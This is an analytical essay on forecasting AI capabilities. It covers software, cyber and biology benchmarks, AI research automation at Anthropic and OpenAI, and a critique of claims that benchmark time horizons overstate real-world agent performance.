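Forecasts of AI benchmarks have more often been too low than too high, but they can miss in either direction even within one domain. In software, forecasters underestimated METR's time horizon and overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. One difference is that SWE-bench Verified scores were approaching their maximum, where faulty tasks and the last hard problems hold them down, while a time horizon has no maximum.

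The kind of software task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the time horizon on easily checked software work at about 20 times METR's figure, up from the author's earlier expectation of about 4 times. That fivefold error, which a single "software" category would have hidden, equals 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

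In cyber security, recent forecasts were mostly too low. The AI Digest survey and the Elo method both underestimated scores on Cybench, and AISI shortened its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. But Cotra overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath, so the error on Cybench depended partly on who was forecasting.

Forecasts about AI and biology have been too low in one case and too high in another. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. The median participant gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to forecasters underestimating how much models could help people without expertise. In Active Site's laboratory trial, forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, but 5.2%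 did. The two results measure different things, since the first is OpenAI's rating of its own models and the second is how novices performed in a lab. Still, a forecaster who had responded to the first error by raising every biology forecast would have made the second error larger.

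## Choosing the trend that fits the question

No single biology trend could have predicted both OpenAI's higher risk rating and the novices' poor results in the laboratory. Forecasters have to identify the exact event that would settle the forecast before they choose a trend.

### Jobs that need several skills

Suppose a job needs three skills, and a model succeeds at them 95%, 90% and 40% of the time. If success at one doesn't affect success at the others, the chance of completing the whole job is

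0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.34

The average of the three rates is 75%, more than twice the model's chance of finishing the job. The average is still too high if the failures aren't independent. The model finishes 40% of jobs if it fails at the stronger skills only when it also fails at the weakest, and 25% if its failures never coincide.

Perfecting the two stronger skills would raise the 34% only to 40%. Improving the weakest skill from 40% to 60% would raise the 34% to 51%.

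An average growth rate is misleading in the same way. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 1 unit a year for the two stronger skills and by 0.5 for the weakest. The model will then finish 80% of jobs after about 3.6 years. A forecaster who applied the average rate of 0.83 to all three skills would predict 2.3 years.

*On Jaggedness* relates this problem to the O-ring model from economics, in which one bad component can ruin the whole product. But the essay argues that employers designed today's jobs before AI existed. While AI is still bad at some steps, employers have a reason to reorganize the work into new sequences made up only of steps that AI does well.

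A person can also take over the weak third part of the job. If they succeed 95% of the time, the success rate for the whole job rises to 81%. If a program can check that part, the model can try again when it fails. With three independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, at least one succeeds 78% of the time, which raises the success rate for the whole job to 67%.

How much this reply helps depends on who is using the model. An experienced hacker can make up for a model's weaknesses, but a laboratory novice can't supply the hands-on skill the model lacks.

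### Reaching a cyber threshold

A cyber threshold is a level of hacking ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Some thresholds are test scores, and others depend on judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes a case that depended on judgment. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety framework, and the company restricted the model to more secure research systems. Astra launched publicly in September. A forecast of when a model would reach "critical" could have come true in August, in September or not at all, depending on whether it counted unreleased models and preliminary evidence.

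For a threshold based on a test, AISI's cyber series at 80% success is the best place to start. Its doubling time of 4.7 months hardly changed when AISI left out any one model, so cyber's own record deserves most of the weight. As an illustration, partial pooling would give it 80% of the weight if true growth rates typically differed between domains by 0.6 doublings a year and the standard error of cyber's rate were 0.3.

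The forecaster also needs a rule for when to abandon the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. Eight hours is 4.9 doublings away, so at AISI's rate models would reach it in August 2027. But Claude Mythos Preview solved every AISI task of eight hours or more in 2026. A sensible rule would have been to re-estimate the rate once models from two different developers scored well above the trend, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did.

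At that point AISI's tasks were too easy to show the new rate. Until harder tests such as its cyber ranges have a longer record, a forecaster has to rely more on trends in software and general capability. If those trends sped up at the same time, the likely cause of the jump is a better general model. If they didn't, the jump may have come from training aimed at hacking, and the forecaster has less reason to expect another jump soon. A forecast for a threshold about real attacks needs a further margin, because the simulated networks in AISI's ranges have no defenders.

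### Helping a novice in a laboratory

The series that would answer this question has only one data point, Active Site's 2025 trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices without it. A growth rate can't be estimated from one point, so partial pooling would use the average of the other domains. That average comes from models writing code and answering questions, so it is very weak evidence about people handling cells.

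Forecasting each step of the work separately makes better use of the evidence. The general trend is a reasonable guide to the planning step, because better models should produce better plans. It is a poor guide to the hands-on step, because in the task that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, most participants failed that step even with a workable plan.

"Materially help" also needs a number. Suppose it means doubling the success rate, from the internet-only group's 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. A trial of Active Site's size could therefore fail to detect that models had passed the threshold.

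A new trial with current models should change the forecast more than anything else. Evidence that AI can correct a novice's technique by watching through a camera should also make the forecast date earlier, because that ability would improve the hands-on step. Higher scores on virology questions should hardly matter, since models already did well on those before the earlier trial. A faster general trend is also weak evidence, because the speed-up that Epoch AI measured came mainly from programming and mathematics.

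### Automating AI research

"Automating AI research" can mean that AI makes research much faster while people still direct it, or that AI does the research without them. The first can happen well before the second. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report in May for missing that possibility.

The average across domains is the right series for forecasting the speed of research, because that forecast is about general progress. Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as requiring that capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is plausibly the cause.

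METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast its models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other developers' models included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. So forecasts about Anthropic and about the whole industry should start from different rates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

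The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if that computing power also doubles. Tadepalli argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that this explains much of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but computing power for experiments is a separate input.

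Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly a tenfold speed-up of researchers' own work, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. Anthropic's figures on who leads the work don't easily explain a speed-up that large. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If Claude had done that share instantly and nothing else had changed, the work would have gone 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Most of a tenfold speed-up would have to come from work that Claude helped with but didn't lead, or from improvements after August.

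A forecast about whether a model will cross a threshold has to state whose judgment counts, because people with access to the same evidence can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has also passed the threshold for doubled progress, while Anthropic says only that it "may imminently" do so.

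The general average deserves much less weight in forecasts of AI doing research without people. OpenAI describes research as a loop in which a failure at any step can hold up the whole process, and it expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the steps that are hardest to automate. Between January and August 2026, its agents did more of every kind of research work, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. Agents may plan badly, or researchers may just prefer to do their own planning. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful, which suggests that limited ability is at least part of the reason.

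*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several well-known forecasters revised their dates after METR's assessment. The assessment is direct evidence about the speed of research, but weaker evidence about full automation, because it mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Agents supplying the ideas behind new models would be better evidence about full automation. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents start to produce such ideas regularly, forecasts of full automation should move earlier.

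### OpenAI's record of delegated research

The most direct published data on AI doing research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released on 18 November. The company estimated how often agents completed, without human help, the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. The success rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough estimates from METR's formula, using a separate slope for each month and a typical length of 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

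| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the recent rates for software. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate until then, its agents would have a 50% chance of completing, without help, a task that takes a person about three working days.

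Success varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The other 75% of the coding tasks can include some that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so Udinmwen (2026), reporting on the same data for TechRadar, is too harsh in calling this a 75% failure rate. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

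These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated. Suppose they gave agents only those two kinds of task, and success stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on the other. If monitoring went from none of the tasks to 39% of them, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% even though the agents had not improved. If researchers instead came to trust the agents with harder tasks, the reported rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

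Success rates for a fixed mix of tasks would solve this problem. Without them, a forecaster should track each kind of work separately and focus mostly on those with low success rates, such as serving code.

### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

Naam says the gap between benchmark horizons and real work is at least 33-fold and widening, and attributes it to benchmarks favouring tasks a computer can mark. An addendum to the article covers three objections: the ECI may be the wrong index, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

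The choice of index probably matters little for the size of the gap. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, so any such conversion is open to doubt. But METR's tasks give a similar ratio. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon should be about eight hours, 40 times Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work.

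The objection about Anthropic explains only part of the gap. Naam's largest ratio for OpenAI, 133, compares its internal work with the best model available from any company. The ratio of 33 compares matching models, so another company's lead can't account for it. Anthropic could still do much better on its own internal work than OpenAI does, but Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published data detailed enough to check.

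Impossible tasks could matter more, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. An agent can't succeed 80% of the time if a quarter of the tasks are impossible. In the October data above, if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. If two-fifths were impossible, it would be 2.4 hours, nine times the original estimate. That is still far short of 33, and it would mean that OpenAI's researchers regularly gave their agents impossible tasks.

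A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time could explain more of the gap than any of these. In METR's comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, a 12-minute task in those estimates would take 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. The ratio would then fall from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

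Naam's internal estimate of 12 minutes is also fragile. It lies in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's work has a similar stretch, a slight change in ability could move the estimate from one end of that range to the other. The ratio of 133 would fall to about 53 if the internal horizon were 30 minutes and rise to about 800 if it were 2 minutes.

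The same problem affects Naam's claim that the gap is widening, which is based on how the 80% horizon changed between June and October. In the table above, the 80% horizon grew by only 30% in seven months, which seems to support the claim. But that figure comes from extending a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, with a different slope for each of the two months. Using the average slope for both months, the 80% horizon grew about fourfold, doubling every three and a half months. We can't tell which estimate is right from four success rates. OpenAI could find out by measuring how often its agents succeed on short tasks of a fixed kind.

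The dispute over growth matters more than the dispute over level for forecasting when agents will do most of a company's research. The 33-fold gap between benchmark and internal horizons is about five doublings. If internal horizons double every four months, as benchmark horizons have, they are about 20 months behind. If they keep growing by only 30% every seven months, closing the gap would take nearly eight years, even if benchmark horizons stopped growing.
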